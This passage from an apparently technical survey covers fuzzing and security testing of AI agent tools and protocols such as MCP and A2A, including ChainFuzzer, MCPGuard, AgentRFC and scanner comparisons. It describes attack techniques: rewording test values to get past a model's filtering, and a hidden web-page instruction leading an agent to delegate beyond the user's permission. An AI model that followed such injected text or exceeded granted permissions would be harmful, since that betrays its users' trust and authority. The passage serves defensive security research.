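Two of VIPER-MCP's cases show how a model can interfere with a test by changing its inputs. One server expected a numeric project identifier in a web address but didn't check that it was a number. The agent replaced an early test value with a plausible number, and no unsafe value got through until the fourth round. On the other server, the agent repeatedly escaped or rewrote characters that looked out of place in a file path, and confirming the vulnerability took eight rounds. One request to each server would have missed both vulnerabilities.

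The model that writes the requests can also refuse to help. Sun and colleagues tried five models in each role on the 130 vulnerable servers:

| Model that writes and judges requests | Servers triggered, across five agent models | Servers triggered with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 to 80 | 72 |
| GLM-4 32B | 71 to 75 | 73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20 to 29 | 22 |
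| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always refused to write the requests, but as the agent it carried out enough of GPT-5.4-mini's requests to trigger 83 servers. A model's refusal to help a tester is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse an attacker. The exact differences between rows are less certain, because the same model wrote the requests and judged the outcomes, and it could have raised its own score by judging leniently.

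### Failures that need several tools

Some vulnerabilities appear only when an agent combines tools. Suppose `book_room` stores any note safely, but another tool later copies the notes into a system command. A hostile note could then run its own command through the second tool. A fuzzer that tests one call at a time would find nothing wrong with `book_room`, and might never test the second tool with a hostile note in the calendar.

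*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such combinations backwards, first finding tools whose inputs can reach a sensitive operation and then looking for other tools that could supply those inputs. The connection can be direct, as when one tool returns a web address and the next accepts one, or indirect, as when one tool writes a file or database record that another reads. A language model discards combinations that make no sense as a task. The team checked 200 of the remaining combinations by hand and found that every connection was real in 183 (91.5%).

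The agent also has to follow the intended chain of tool calls. ChainFuzzer writes a request, runs it and compares the agent's calls with that chain. If they differ, a language model identifies the cause, such as a file that no earlier step created, and changes only the part of the request near the failure. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.

On the 200 sampled chains, this repair raised the share of runs that followed the whole chain from 27% to 95%, and the share of requests that worked five times in a row from 9.5% to 92.5%. If every unrepaired request had the same 27% chance of success, only about 0.14% (0.27⁵) would have passed all five runs. So a few of the original requests must have worked nearly every time, and many hardly ever.

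Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a test value in the user's request or in outside material that a tool reads, then checks what happens at the sensitive operation. If the model blocks the value, ChainFuzzer tries again with the value in a different form.

ChainFuzzer's evaluation covered 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools and used GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. ChainFuzzer reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them (82.74%) needed more than one tool. Without chain extraction, it found only the 63 that needed a single tool. Without request repair, it found 96, and without varying the test values, it found 132.

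These numbers are hard to compare with VIPER-MCP's, partly because only 199 tools contained a reachable sensitive operation, so many of the 365 findings probably share a final tool. Developers might remove several findings by fixing one tool, and the 82.74% figure may partly reflect how many routes lead to the same tool.

The standard of proof also varies. For the 121 command-execution findings, ChainFuzzer requires only that the test value influence the arguments of a function that runs commands. For code execution, database queries and templates, it also requires a visible effect. Of the 365 findings, 225 depend on a malicious user typing the request. That threat is serious for a company that offers an agent to strangers, but much less serious for people who run an agent on their own computer and could type the command themselves. Wu and colleagues report no CVE identifiers or developer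 confirmations.

### Whether to test through the agent or directly

The clearest difference between testing through the agent and fuzzing tools directly is in the time and tokens used. ChainFuzzer made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one a second, and used 120.8 million tokens, about 330,000 for each finding. VIPER-MCP took an average of 15 minutes per server, nearly all of it in the second phase. At that rate, scanning 39,884 repositories one after another would take about 430 days. ToFu, which fuzzes tools directly, calls a language model only twice per tool, before fuzzing starts, and can then run dozens of tool calls a second.

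Randomness adds to the cost. If a request triggers a failure in a fraction q of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), rounded up.

This is 5 runs for q = 0.5, 29 for q = 0.1, and 299 for q = 0.01. One clean run of a request therefore shows very little, while a direct call to a tool that has been reset usually gives the same result each time.

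Testing through the agent is useful because it is realistic. Every failure it finds comes with the request that caused it, so a developer can see how a user or attacker would trigger the failure. Of the two routes, only this one can reveal a misleading tool description, a misread date or a permission that the user didn't mean to grant.

For faults in tool code, however, the model's filtering makes the test less reliable. A clean result may only mean that the model removed a dangerous character before calling the tool. The tool would still be vulnerable, because another model may leave the character in, another program may call the tool directly, or an attacker may find a wording that gets past the filter, as VIPER-MCP did.

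It therefore seems best to fuzz tool code directly, then use requests to find which serious faults an agent can reach. Faults that no request has reached are less urgent but should still be repaired. To test whether the agent understands its users, the tester should start with requests. In either case, the tester should save the exact call the model wrote. If replaying it without the model causes the same failure, the problem is in the tool or the call. If the tool handles the call correctly, the tester should check whether the call matches what the user wanted.

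## Testing message sequences, sessions and agent protocols

Many tools and protocols keep state, so earlier messages affect how they handle the next one. Replaying a single saved call therefore reproduces a failure only if no earlier call contributed to it. Testers have to find sequences of messages that the target accepts, and a message that works in one sequence may fail in another.

### Well-formed messages at the wrong moment

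In the 2025-era version of MCP, a session begins with an `initialize` exchange in which the client and server list the optional features they support. One of these is elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information through the client. A client may support form mode (the user fills in fields), URL mode (the user opens a web page), or both.

A message can match the MCP schema in every field and still violate the specification. In an example from Sun and colleagues' work on MCPGuard, a system that compares the official SDKs with the specification, a server sends an `elicitation/create` request in URL mode to a client that has declared only form mode. They point out that the request alone can't prove the violation. A test also has to establish who sent it, that initialization had finished, which modes the client had declared, and what happened to the request afterwards. One SDK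 function that MCPGuard examined checked whether the client supported elicitation at all, but not whether it supported the requested mode.

Since the July 2026 revision, every request carries the client's capabilities, so a checker should no longer need to refer back to a handshake. But the tools themselves still have state. For example, once someone books a room, the room is unavailable to later requests.

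A fuzzer has to bring the target into a particular state before it can test that state, so a fuzzer that sends only one message per run never gets past the initial state. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to send a prefix of valid messages that brings the target to the chosen state, and then the mutated message.

Prefixes make testing slow. AFLNet, a 2020 protocol fuzzer that many later ones build on, starts the server for each sequence, sends the messages one at a time with pauses between them, and then shuts the server down. In *APFuzz*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran AFLNet on 13 network servers and measured 0.7 to 14.5 sequences a second.

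### Matching outputs to inputs

Ten tools allow 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences of four calls, if tools can be repeated. At three sequences a second, a fuzzer could run them all in under an hour, but only with one fixed set of arguments per tool. With ten sets of arguments per tool, there are 100 possible calls and 100⁴ = 100 million sequences, which would take more than a year to run.

Most of these sequences fail for an obvious reason. Take three invented tools:

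- `create_booking` makes a booking and returns its `booking_id`;
- `read_booking` takes a `booking_id` and returns the details;
- `delete_booking` takes a `booking_id` and removes the booking.

The first tool is a producer of identifiers, and the other two are consumers. A consumer can't succeed until a producer has run, so every useful sequence has to start with `create_booking`. A deleted booking can't be read or deleted again, which rules out some more. For sequences of four calls, the numbers are as follows:

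| Rule | Sequences left |
|---|---|
| No rule | 81 |
| Every identifier comes from an earlier reply | 27 |
| The booking also still exists | 19 |

The reduction can be larger with more tools. If nine of ten tools need an identifier that only the tenth produces, the first rule alone cuts 10,000 sequences to 1,000.

RESTler, Atlidakis and colleagues' cloud-service fuzzer that copies identifiers from one reply into the next request, applies both rules. It derives the first from the service's published specification by finding request types whose output another type needs as input. It derives the second from the service's replies during testing. If the service refuses request C after the sequence A, B, RESTler avoids that combination in future. *REST-ler* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, tested the fuzzer on GitLab, a service for hosting code, and concluded that effective fuzzing needed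 these techniques.

The number of remaining sequences still grows quickly. *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes three ways RESTler can search them. An exhaustive search extends every existing sequence with every compatible request. A faster version adds each request to at most one existing sequence, so ten request types produce at most ten new sequences per round. However, it may never try some orders. A random walk picks a valid sequence and adds a random request.

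A tester should still send some of the sequences that the rules exclude. For example, if `read_booking` returns the details of a deleted booking, the tool has a fault that only the sequence create, delete, read will reveal. If the tool refuses the call, one run is enough, and the fuzzer can stop extending that sequence.

Finding the dependencies between requests is the weak point. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) criticises RESTler and a similar tool for using simple heuristics that miss real dependencies and report false ones. For instance, when two requests both need a `booking_id`, it can look as if one supplies it to the other.

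Agent tools can make this harder. RESTler reads OpenAPI specifications, which define the expected responses as well as the requests (*WuppieFuzz*, 2025). The entry for `book_room` describes its four arguments but not its reply, which is a line of text. A tester can instead run each tool once, collect the values in the replies and try them as arguments elsewhere. With 20 values and 30 string arguments, that takes 600 calls. The tester also has to try a made-up value wherever a returned one worked. A `note` accepts any short identifier, so accepting a returned value doesn't indicate a dependency, but a `booking_id` should accept the real value and reject the made-up one.

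### Learning an automaton from replies

Matching identifiers doesn't reveal every rule about the order of calls. For example, a tool may require a user to confirm a payment before an order ships, even though no value passes between the two calls. To find such rules, a tester can try to reconstruct the target's state model, usually as a finite automaton, which is a list of states with the calls that lead from one to another.

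In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, the classic algorithm for learning an automaton by experiment. The idea is to treat two histories as the same state if every call that follows gets the same reply after either history.

Suppose the booking tools let the caller choose a booking's name and never allow anyone to reuse it. The tester always uses the name "workshop" and resets the tools before each run. After each history, the tester tries all three calls:

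| Calls already made | `create` | `read` | `delete` | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Refused | Refused | New |
| `create` | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Live |
| `create`, `delete` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Deleted |

The three patterns differ, so there are at least three states. To find the transitions, the tester makes each call from each state and compares the resulting pattern with those in the table. After `create` and then `read`, the pattern is the same as after `create` alone, so `read` leaves the booking in the Live state. After `create` and then `delete`, no further call changes anything. No new pattern appears, so the learner stops and proposes an automaton with three states.

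With n states and k kinds of call, the full table has at most nk + 1 histories, each followed by k calls. Here that is 10 × 3 = 30 replies, and the tester can get them all from 21 runs because the longer runs include the shorter ones. A target with 50 states and ten kinds of call would need 501 × 10 = 5,010 replies. More replies can be needed when states respond the same way to the next call and differ only after two or three calls. But the number of replies needed depends on the number of states, while the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

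The finished automaton can be useful before any fuzzing. If it contained a transition from Deleted back to Live, a developer would see that someone could revive a deleted booking.

Angluin proved that the algorithm finds the exact automaton if something can confirm each proposal or supply a counterexample. A real tool can't do this, so the tester has to check each proposal with more sequences and may miss a difference. Suppose a booking becomes permanent after five reads. The learner above reads it once or twice, detects no change and treats the booking as being in the same state however many times it has been read. It will find the missing state only if a later test reads the booking five times and then tries to delete it. *Inferring State Machine from the Protocol Implementation via Large Language Model* (2024) similarly criticizes dynamic analysis in general for often overlooking important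 transitions because the tests don't reach them.

The method also assumes that the tester already has an accepted version of each call, that the target always replies the same way to the same sequence, and that resetting the target is quick. A tool that returns a new random identifier each time breaks the second assumption unless the tester replaces the identifiers with fixed labels. The proof concerns abstract automata, so it isn't evidence that the method finds many faults in agent tools.

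### Watching the program's state variables

A tester who has the target's source code can look inside the program for its state. AFLNet instead treats the status codes in the server's responses as states, and the user has to write code to extract them. Wang and colleagues note that some protocols have no such codes, and that others use one code for several situations. For example, FTP and HTTP use 200 to acknowledge many different commands. MCP would be a poor target for AFLNet's method, because the `isError` flag has only two values.

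APFuzz looks for the variables in which programmers store the state, usually under names such as INIT and READY. It first analyses the code to collect every plausible candidate, including variables that the program both reads and changes while handling network messages, and variables that can take one of a set of named values. The broader of its rules found 2,263 candidates in OpenSSL, an encryption library, where people had identified three state variables by hand.

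To narrow the list, the team ran AFLNet for 30 minutes and recorded the values each candidate variable took. APFuzz keeps variables with three to nine different values and prioritizes those with "state" in their names. For OpenSSL, this left three variables.

But the filter kept nothing for three of the ten servers the team listed, and for those they used earlier manual annotations. The team suggests that 30 minutes was too short. The process is therefore less automatic than the phrase "automatic greybox protocol fuzzing" in the paper's title implies.

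On average, APFuzz covered 10.03% more branches than AFLNet in 24-hour runs. The gains were very uneven:

| Server | States in APFuzz's model | Branch coverage | Speed in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exim (email) | 4.2 | +46.0% | 3.0 times |
| Dnsmasq (internet names) | 1 | +35.9% | 6.3 times |
| TinyDTLS (encryption) | 1 | +15.9% | 16.9 times |
| Forked-daapd (media) | 1 | +15.3% | 2.8 times |
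| Pure-FTPd (file transfer) | 74.4 | +7.9% | 4.2 times |

The table shows the five largest gains. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last two columns are relative to AFLNet. Without Exim and Dnsmasq, the average gain over the other 11 servers falls to 4.4%.

In three of the five cases, APFuzz distinguished only one state, so telling states apart can't have helped there. Speed is a more likely explanation. HNPFuzzer, which mainly makes AFLNet faster, gained 34.0% on Dnsmasq. APFuzz also has new mutation operators, and the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The crash counts don't identify the cause either. APFuzz found 13 distinct crashes and AFLNet 8, but two other fuzzers found 12 each.

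A more basic difficulty for agent tools is that APFuzz instruments C and C++ programs whose state fits in a few variables, while the state of `book_room` is the whole calendar, which is probably in a database. A tester could record the calendar after each call, but almost every accepted booking would then count as a new state. The tester would have to choose a few features to record, such as whether the room is free and whether the booking has started.

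### Asking a language model

Most protocols have documentation that people can read but fuzzers can't. Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, built ChatAFL, an extension of AFLNet that gets this knowledge from a language model. It uses the model in three ways:

- Before fuzzing, the model writes a template for each type of message, with markers for the parts that may change. The fuzzer then mutates mostly those parts.
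- The model adds missing types of message to the recorded sequences that serve as seeds.
- If 512 sequences in a row reach nothing new, the fuzzer sends the model the recent exchange with the server and requests a message that would lead to another state.

The team first tested each use on the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), which controls audio and video playback. They gave GPT-3.5 no specification and relied on what it had learned in training. In all 50 answers, its templates for nine of the ten message types matched the ones two researchers had written from the official document. For the tenth, PLAY, it left out an optional field in 15 answers.

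The seeds contained only four of the ten message types, so the researchers had the model write 100 requests and insert them into existing sequences. The model put 99% of them in legal positions. The server accepted 55.1%, and another 20.4% were types it didn't support. The remaining 24.5% failed because they contained the wrong session identifier. The server creates that identifier at run time, so the model could not have known it from the protocol. When the researchers inserted the real identifier, the server accepted all of these requests. RESTler looks for this same dependency, and a fuzzer for agent tools will need to handle it even if a model writes the calls.

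The model was also good at suggesting the next message. The team requested 100 suggestions in each of four states. Between 69% and 89% of them led to a different state, and at most 10% were illegal in the current state.

The main experiment used the text-based protocols in a standard benchmark. ChatAFL covered 47.6% more state transitions than AFLNet but only 5.8% more code. It also found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, while AFLNet found three.

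Wang and colleagues later reran ChatAFL and AFLNet on eight text-based servers. They reported that ChatAFL recorded between 7% and 66% more transitions on every server but covered 2.13% fewer branches on average. The deficit comes from one server, Kamailio, where ChatAFL covered 24.2% fewer branches. On the other seven, it covered 1.0% more on average. ChatAFL's advantage in transitions therefore seems real, but its advantage in code coverage looks small and may depend on the choice of servers. The two measures can differ because a new transition between two response codes often runs code that earlier tests have already covered.

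ChatAFL's templates work only for text. APFuzz uses a model to divide binary messages into fields. It correctly located 93% of the fields for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, but only 24% for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. These percentages include fields that it split into several or joined with others.

ChatAFL depends on the model having learned the protocol in training, which is a more serious limitation for agent tools. GPT-3.5's training data evidently included the RTSP specification, but no model will have been trained on the rules of a company's private booking server, so the tester has to supply the tool descriptions.

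*LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents Chatfume, which starts from documentation supplied by the user. A language model picks out the important states and writes a short Python program that generates random sequences of them. A second program, also supplied by the user, fills in the actual messages. After each batch of tests, the model reads the results and may add or remove states. One program can produce any number of sequences, so Chatfume uses fewer tokens than ChatAFL. The team reported 12 potential bugs in three programs and sent them to the developers for confirmation. *AFL-ICP* (2026) gives models an even smaller role. They write the code that connects AFLNet to four industrial protocols but take no part in the fuzzing itself.

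A language model can also extract state machines from source code. ProtocolGPT, the system in *Inferring State Machine from the Protocol Implementation via Large Language Model*, did this for six protocol implementations with a precision above 90%, but precision does not measure how many transitions it missed.

### Writing the model down

Once a tester has worked out the state model, FANDANGO can generate tests from it. In the protocol version, Liggesmeyer and colleagues label each message in the grammar with its sender. For the booking tools, a tester might write this, in simplified notation:

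```text
<session> ::= <client:create> <server:created> <use>
<use>     ::= <client:read> <server:details> <use>
            | <client:delete> <server:deleted>

where <read>.<id> == <created>.<id>
where <delete>.<id> == <created>.<id>
```

Here `<use>` is the Live state. Reading the booking returns the session to that state, and deleting the booking ends the session. The constraints link each request to a value in an earlier reply, a link that an ordinary state model can't express. FANDANGO sends the client's messages, parses the server's replies and chooses the next message to cover parts of the grammar it hasn't tried.

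The grammar also acts as a test oracle. If the server confirmed a deletion with the details of a different booking, the reply wouldn't fit the grammar or its constraints. FANDANGO can use the same file to act as the server and test how a client handles unusual replies. This is worth testing because an agent's client has to deal with servers that other people control.

Liggesmeyer and colleagues report that FANDANGO can cover more code and find more bugs than mutation-based fuzzers such as AFLNet. But someone has to write the grammar first. If the tester derives it entirely from the target's behaviour, it will contain the target's mistakes. For example, if a server let users read deleted bookings, the grammar would allow this too.

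### What a specification adds

MCP's own messages have a specification, so MCPGuard can show how much one helps a tester. In one of its two methods for checking SDKs, ordinary code compares each rule in the machine-readable schema with the corresponding check in the SDK. For example, the schema requires a field called `costPriority` to be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK checks only that it is a number. MCPGuard confirmed the gap by passing in 1001.0, which the SDK accepted.

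Rules about behaviour exist only in prose, so MCPGuard collects sentences containing words such as MUST and finds the relevant SDK functions. GPT-5.5 then judges three times whether the code omits a required check. A final stage examines the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a sequence of messages that would break the rule.

That last stage removed most of the candidates that the model had flagged. It kept only 5 of 39 behavioural candidates, compared with 27 of 44 from the schema. One was rejected because an outer layer of the SDK checked whether initialization had finished, even though the function that the model analysed didn't. MCPGuard also found no relevant code for about 30% of the 485 behavioural rules, so it couldn't check those.

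MCPGuard confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, or 25 distinct gaps, since seven occur in both. The SDKs' developers reproduced them. Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite and every required check in an independent suite. These suites mostly send valid messages and check the replies. A suite that tried to send a malformed value might still miss a gap, because a client built with the same SDK can block the value. Testers should therefore write malformed messages directly, without an SDK.

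The team also sent malformed values to 32 public servers run by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 completed the handshake and accepted invalid website and icon addresses in its metadata. This shows that gaps in an SDK can spread to the servers built on it, but neither value is dangerous unless a program later opens or displays it. Of the 21 servers that supported requests to read a resource, 15 rejected an invalid identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it. All these tests used the November 2025 version of MCP.

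A tester without the specification could have sent the same values and seen the same replies, but would often have had no reason to think the replies were wrong. The tester could guess from the name `websiteUrl` that "hello" isn't a valid value, but not from the name `costPriority` that the maximum is 1.

Comparing the two SDKs would have helped. These are the 22 different gaps in enforcing the schema:

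| Which SDK lacks the check | Gaps | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Only Python | 6 | One SDK accepts the value, the other rejects it |
| Only TypeScript | 11 | One SDK accepts the value, the other rejects it |
| Both | 5 | Both accept the value |

With the right inputs, a tester could therefore have noticed 17 of the 22 gaps without reading the specification, but would still have had to decide which SDK was right. The five shared gaps would have looked like correct behaviour. So would the two website and icon faults in the public servers, since every server responded alike. Elicitation in the wrong mode would also look correct, because an automaton learned from an SDK that allows it would include it as a legal step.

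### Messages between agents

Agents also send messages to one another. A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol from Google, lets an agent publish a card listing its skills and receive tasks from other agents. A task moves from "submitted" to "working" and then to "completed", "failed" or "canceled". A request to cancel a task can therefore be well formed but arrive after the task has finished.

Messages between agents are harder to test than tool calls for three reasons. They are often written in ordinary language, so the receiving agent may react differently each time it gets the same message. Either side can start an exchange, so the fuzzer may have to play both roles. An agent can also pass a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, and a tester who sees only one exchange won't know whether the last agent exceeded the user's permission. Wang and colleagues observe that existing protocol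 fuzzing research focuses on one client and one server, and they exclude protocols with more parties from their work.

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) use a different approach, model checking. They extract the rules from a protocol's documents, noting whether each is compulsory, recommended or optional. For MCP, they found 37 rules in eight documents. They then translate the rules into TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and steps, and add the actions of an attacker. The program TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a security principle. If it finds one, it outputs the steps that led there, and a second program replays those steps against a real SDK.

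One of their 11 principles is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A].

Here original_caps[A] is the set of actions agent A may take, and delegation[A][B] is the set A allows B to take. The rule fails if, for example, A may only read the calendar but lets B delete bookings as well. TLC can find such a case in an A2A model because the protocol doesn't prevent it.

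Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and report 33 violations. A violation isn't necessarily a bug. For example, A2A's specification doesn't limit delegation, so an A2A program that allows the example above complies with it. They account for this by labelling each principle by whether the protocol requires it, recommends it or doesn't mention it. A developer can treat a broken requirement as a bug, but a missing rule is for the protocol's designers to address.

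They also modelled protocols in combination. Suppose an agent reads a web page through an MCP tool, and a bridge passes the text to another agent over A2A. An instruction hidden in the page could then lead the second agent to delegate more than the user allowed, and testing either protocol alone wouldn't reveal it. TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 principles they checked across five such combinations. The failure rate is probably this high more because the protocols specify so little for bridges than because of faults in any particular product. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed agent protocol, adopts this concern about combinations and tries to prevent the problem by building delegation limits into each agent's credentials.

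There is much less evidence about real software. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers and say the tests confirmed violations, but they describe this work as ongoing and are withholding the details until developers have had time to respond. Some of the MCP tests inspect the source code for a missing check instead of sending messages. The models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities, so a principle that holds in them might fail in a larger system.

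AgentRFC also replays a limited number of planned attacks, whereas a fuzzer would try thousands of variations. Based on the methods in this section, such a fuzzer might act as one of the agents, take its first messages from the other agent's card, and use the task's status as the state. For an oracle, it could give itself permission only to read the calendar, request a deletion in many ways, and check after each attempt whether the booking still exists.

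## How much a fuzzing result proves

Suppose a fuzzer that has permission only to read a calendar asks an agent 300 times to delete a booking, and the booking is still there after every attempt. The agent may be enforcing the limit, or the fuzzer may never have found wording that gets past it. One successful deletion would prove far more, because it would show that this version of the agent, in this configuration, can exceed the caller's permission. Anyone with the saved request could check this.

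To support a reported failure, testers have to show that it recurs when they replay the input and that it breaks a rule the developer would accept. A run that finds no failures needs much more support, because testers use it as evidence about inputs they never tried.

### Failures that come and go

The earlier formula for repeating an agent's request works for any failure that appears in a fixed share of independent runs. If a failure appears in 20% of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it is

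n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 = 13.4, rounded up to 14.

This matters most after a repair. A developer who changes the code and replays the input once has an 80% chance of seeing it pass even if the change did nothing. Fourteen clean replays are good evidence that the old 20% failure rate has fallen, but they don't show that the fault is gone. If the repair only reduced the rate to 2%, there would still be about a 75% chance that all 14 replays pass.

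The runs also have to be independent. If the failure depends on a slow outside service, 14 replays within the same minute may all run under the same conditions and provide little more evidence than one.

### What a clean run bounds

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

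p = 3 / n.

The rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 1% after 300 trials with no failures. Within that bound, a tool that handles 10,000 calls a day could still fail nearly 100 times a day. A bound of one in 100 million would take 300 million calls without a failure, or about 81 days at 43 calls a second, roughly the speed that ToFu reached.

The bound applies only to inputs generated the same way as the test inputs. If a generator fills the `note` field of `book_room` with only letters and spaces, the test can't show whether the tool handles apostrophes, no matter how many calls run without a failure.

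A mutation campaign violates this sampling assumption. In the earlier example of changing one byte of a working booking, the tool accepted 1,460 mutants, but 1,382 of them changed only the note. At that rate, only about 16 of 300 accepted mutants would change the room or a date, so the clean run bounds the failure rate for those fields at about 17%, not 1%.

Coverage-guided fuzzing also breaks the independence assumption, because the fuzzer chooses its seeds according to earlier results. Once a booking reaches new code, the fuzzer may derive hundreds of others from it, most with the same dates. If the tool handles those dates correctly once, it will probably do so every time. Fuzzing can also make the tool look less reliable than it is in ordinary use, because a fuzzer that seeks out unusual behaviour may cause failures much more often than ordinary users would.

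Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a different estimate from ecology. He treats each kind of program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species, and each test input as a captured animal. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new species is

U = f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. If 3,000 calls to a tool include six paths that only one call took, the chance that the next call takes a new path is about 0.2%.

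Böhme tested such estimates on six programs, running the fuzzer AFL for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though AFL's choices are biased in the way described above. He calls this evidence preliminary.

For agent tools, code paths may be a poor choice of species. The invented `read_note` tool may run exactly the same code for a file inside its folder and one outside, so a count of code paths would miss the difference. The tester would have to count opening a file outside the folder as a separate species. The estimate also describes only this fuzzer's next input. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a short roadmap for such statistics, limits the estimate of residual risk to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An attacker who reads the source code may do much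 better.

### How far scanners of MCP servers agree

In *Rethinking MCP Security* (July 2026), Pei Chen, Baichao An and colleagues tested security scanners on a much larger set of servers than any fuzzing study has used. They collected 64,611 MCP servers with distinct repository addresses from ten public catalogues. Language-model agents wrote the files needed to install each server, with up to five attempts, and got 37,288 (57.7%) running.

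"Running" here means the server completed the opening exchange and returned a valid list of its tools. Many of the servers Ananto and colleagues tested did this and still failed on every call.

The team ran eight scanners on the 37,288 servers. Some scanners read source code, some read only tool descriptions, and a few send test calls, so most aren't fuzzers. One scanner, A.I.G, has two modes. For the last column below, the team compiled 38 servers affected by ten publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The totals vary because some scanners couldn't process every server.

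| Scanner | Servers flagged | Precision in a manual check | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | 80.0% | 45.5% | 26 of 35 |
| A.I.G, dynamic mode | 61.0% | 10.4% | 2 of 34 |
| Agent-Scan | 45.9% | 28.2% | 16 of 32 |
| A.I.G, static mode | 43.3% | 57.0% | 16 of 34 |
| mcp-armor | 40.6% | 20.3% | 4 of 21 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 26.5% | 24.6% | 7 of 33 |
| nova-proximity | 8.8% | 52.8% | 0 of 4 |
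| mcp-gateway | 2.6% | 96.9% | 0 of 35 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 0.5% | 74.0% | 0 of 26 |

Of the servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner, and none were flagged by all eight. The first figure means very little, because about 99% of servers would have been flagged at least once if the scanners had raised alarms at random at the rates in the table.

To measure agreement between two scanners, the team divided the number of servers that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The average was 15.66%. Scores on this measure are always low for scanners with very different alarm rates. MCPSafetyScanner and MCPScan could score no more than about 1% even if MCPScan flagged every server that MCPSafetyScanner did. But even the best pair, MCPScan and the dynamic mode of A.I.G, agreed no better than chance, scoring 47.80% when random alarms at their rates would give about 53%.

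For the manual check, two reviewers examined 685 alerts from 100 servers, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted an alert only if the evidence showed vulnerable behaviour or a reachable unsafe flow of data, so alerts that nobody could verify lowered the scanner's precision. The reported precision of 45.53% is the unweighted average of the nine rows. Pooling the alerts gives 40.3% (276 accepted out of 685), and weighting each row by the number of servers flagged gives roughly 34%. By all three measures, most alerts were wrong or unproven, though none of the figures is the precision of "MCP scanners" in general.

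In many false alarms, scanners reported an ability as a vulnerability. Some reported leaked credentials because a schema had a field named "token", even though the field was only for the caller to enter a token. Scanners that probe servers through a language model sometimes counted a failed attack as evidence of risk.

Nearly all of mcp-gateway's alerts were right, but it found none of the 35 known vulnerable servers it examined. If those were independent trials, the exact form of the rule of three would put its detection rate at no more than about 8%. But the servers share at most ten vulnerabilities, and counting only ten independent misses would raise that limit to 26%.

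The results also depend on the scanners' settings. In the VIPER-MCP comparison, MCPSafetyScanner flagged 43% of harmless servers, compared with 0.5% of all servers here. Pei Chen and colleagues used Qwen3 235B for every scanner that needs a language model and limited each to five iterations per server. Different settings may explain much of the gap, which is a good reason to publish them.

In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, a single rater labelled 294 of a scanner's findings and 120 files it had passed before the census estimated how common weaknesses were. The scanner's pooled precision was 0.56, and the census corrected the count for each class of weakness by that class's own precision. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers and ran existing scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, recognised only four, so a clean result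 from it was almost no evidence that a server was safe, though it may have improved since.

### Whether fault-injection tests support their conclusions

In fault injection, a tester deliberately corrupts what a tool does or returns and watches how the agent responds. Suppose `book_room` replies "B-204 reserved" without recording anything, and the agent tells the user the room is booked. The test shows that a false reply can end up in the agent's answer. It doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence, unless the agent had checked the calendar before answering and seen no booking.

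*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this distinction matters. It used simulated retail and airline tasks with four faults: an altered return date, an altered payment type, an altered product option, and an update that the tool acknowledged but didn't carry out. Each fault had 30 cases in which an agent could use ordinary tool calls to see evidence against the false information before using it. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave a model a faulty task only if it had first solved the same task without the fault. This produced 1,191 runs.

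The suppressed update gives the clearest result. The main analysis used 141 runs, one for each combination of case and model. The number of runs in each row of the table below is calculated from the percentages the team published for each model.

| When the agent saw contrary evidence | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 (30%) |
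| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| Total | 141 | 101 (72%) |

One can correctly report that agents trusted a false reply in 72% of runs, but only 17 of those 101 cases show them doing so despite contrary evidence. Most of the 72% reflects agents that didn't check in time. Among the 57 runs where agents had contrary evidence, they trusted the false reply in 30%, and that figure is shaky because two models supplied 54 of the runs. He and colleagues caution that the comparison between agents that checked in time and those that didn't is descriptive, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

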